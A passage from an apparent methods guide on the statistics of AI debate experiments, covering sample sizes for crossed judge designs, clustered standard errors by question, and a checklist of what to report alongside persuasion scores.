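(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 debates

The crossed design usually needs fewer. When two judges read the same transcripts, every debate on which they agree cancels out of the difference between their win rates, and only the disagreements add noise. If D is the share of debates on which they disagree, the number needed is about

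(1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − 0.05²) / 0.05²

With 20% disagreement, the design needs about 620 debates, each read by both judges, instead of 3,140 split between them. In a typical result, one judge would favour the debater in about 78 of the disputed debates and the other in about 47. The number of debates needed rises with disagreement. At 50%, it is about 1,560, half of 3,140, but because both judges read each one, the design takes almost as many verdicts as separate samples would. The same approach works for comparing two debaters who face a common opponent on the same questions.

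These formulas assume independent debates, and debates on the same question often aren't. Suppose an experimenter collects 20 verdicts on each of 47 questions, 940 in all, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The 940 verdicts contain about as much information as 196 independent ones, so the standard error is 3.6 points, compared with 1.6 from the simple formula. Bringing it below about 3.3 points would require new questions, because even thousands more verdicts on these 47 would not be enough.

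Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy, but they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent. They note that this makes the probability overconfident and that the proper correction would be to average within each problem first.

The remedy is to cluster the standard errors by question. The experimenter can average a debater's results on each question and calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages, or resample whole questions with all their verdicts. If several questions concern one story, the story should be the cluster. Clustering can also make the standard error smaller. When a debater defends both answers to a question and the judge picks the same answer each time, the debater wins exactly once, so that question adds less noise than two independent debates would. Clustering also keeps repeated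 votes on a transcript from counting as new debates.

### What to report with a persuasion score

Miyaguchi and Johnston recommend that competitions publish the agreement between judges, the effects of model families and the sensitivity to length along with the scores. For a debate experiment, a reader needs at least the following:

- The exact version and prompt of every judge, and whether that judge or a related model helped to tune the debaters or select their arguments.
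- A separate score from each judge, including one that had no part in the tuning, and how often the judges agree. Claims about people also need human verdicts.
- What the judge could read, and how it answered before the debate.
- The opponents, the length of the arguments and the number of rounds.
- Win rates for each speaking order and each assigned answer, before averaging.
- The numbers of questions, debates and verdicts, with a margin of error clustered by question.
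- Where the correct answers are known, how often the judge accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. As Elasky and colleagues note, accuracy alone can hide the direction of a judge's mistakes.
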